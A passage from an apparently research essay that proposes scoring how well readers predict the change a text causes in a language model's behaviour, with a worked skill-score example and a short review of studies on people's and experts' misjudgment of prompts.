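4. Have them predict the direction and size of each change, and say how confident they are.
5. Compare the predictions with the measurements.

Readers who have seen the output can find an explanation for almost anything, which is why their predictions have to come first. If fᵢ is the predicted change for text i and mᵢ is the measured change, one possible score is

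skill = 1 − Σ (fᵢ − mᵢ)² / Σ mᵢ².

A reader who predicts every change exactly scores 1, and a reader who always predicts no change scores 0. Suppose the measured changes for three texts are 2, −1 and 0. Predictions of 1, 0 and 0 score 0.6, while predictions of −1, 1 and 0 score −1.6, which is worse than predicting no change for every text. Separate scores for each kind of text would show which kinds have effects that readers can predict. Most readers don't think in log-odds, so they could give probabilities and the researchers could convert them to log-odds.

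No published study seems to do all of this. Karny and colleagues came closest. They had 80 people each write a system prompt for an emotional support chatbot and, before chatting with it, rate how strongly it would show each trait. The average ratings differed significantly from the tool's scores for 11 of the 15 traits analyzed, counting opposites such as "empathetic" and "unempathetic" separately.

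That is weak evidence that people misjudge prompts. The study compared the participants' ratings with activations, not with what the chatbots wrote, and the participants could not have known how the tool's scale worked. Someone could rank every prompt correctly and still give ratings that were too high on average. The participants also judged only prompts they had written themselves.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 participants predicted a model's answers to follow-up questions. They were correct 61.4% of the time, and 63.4% after reading the model's explanation of its earlier answer. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, which is a good reason to record confidence separately from accuracy. The study did not measure how well people predict the change a text causes.

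Experts can also be wrong about prompts in their own field. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested prompts meant to help models predict world events. After correction for the number of comparisons, only one prompt had a significant effect, and it made the models less accurate. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting such events, wrote that prompt.
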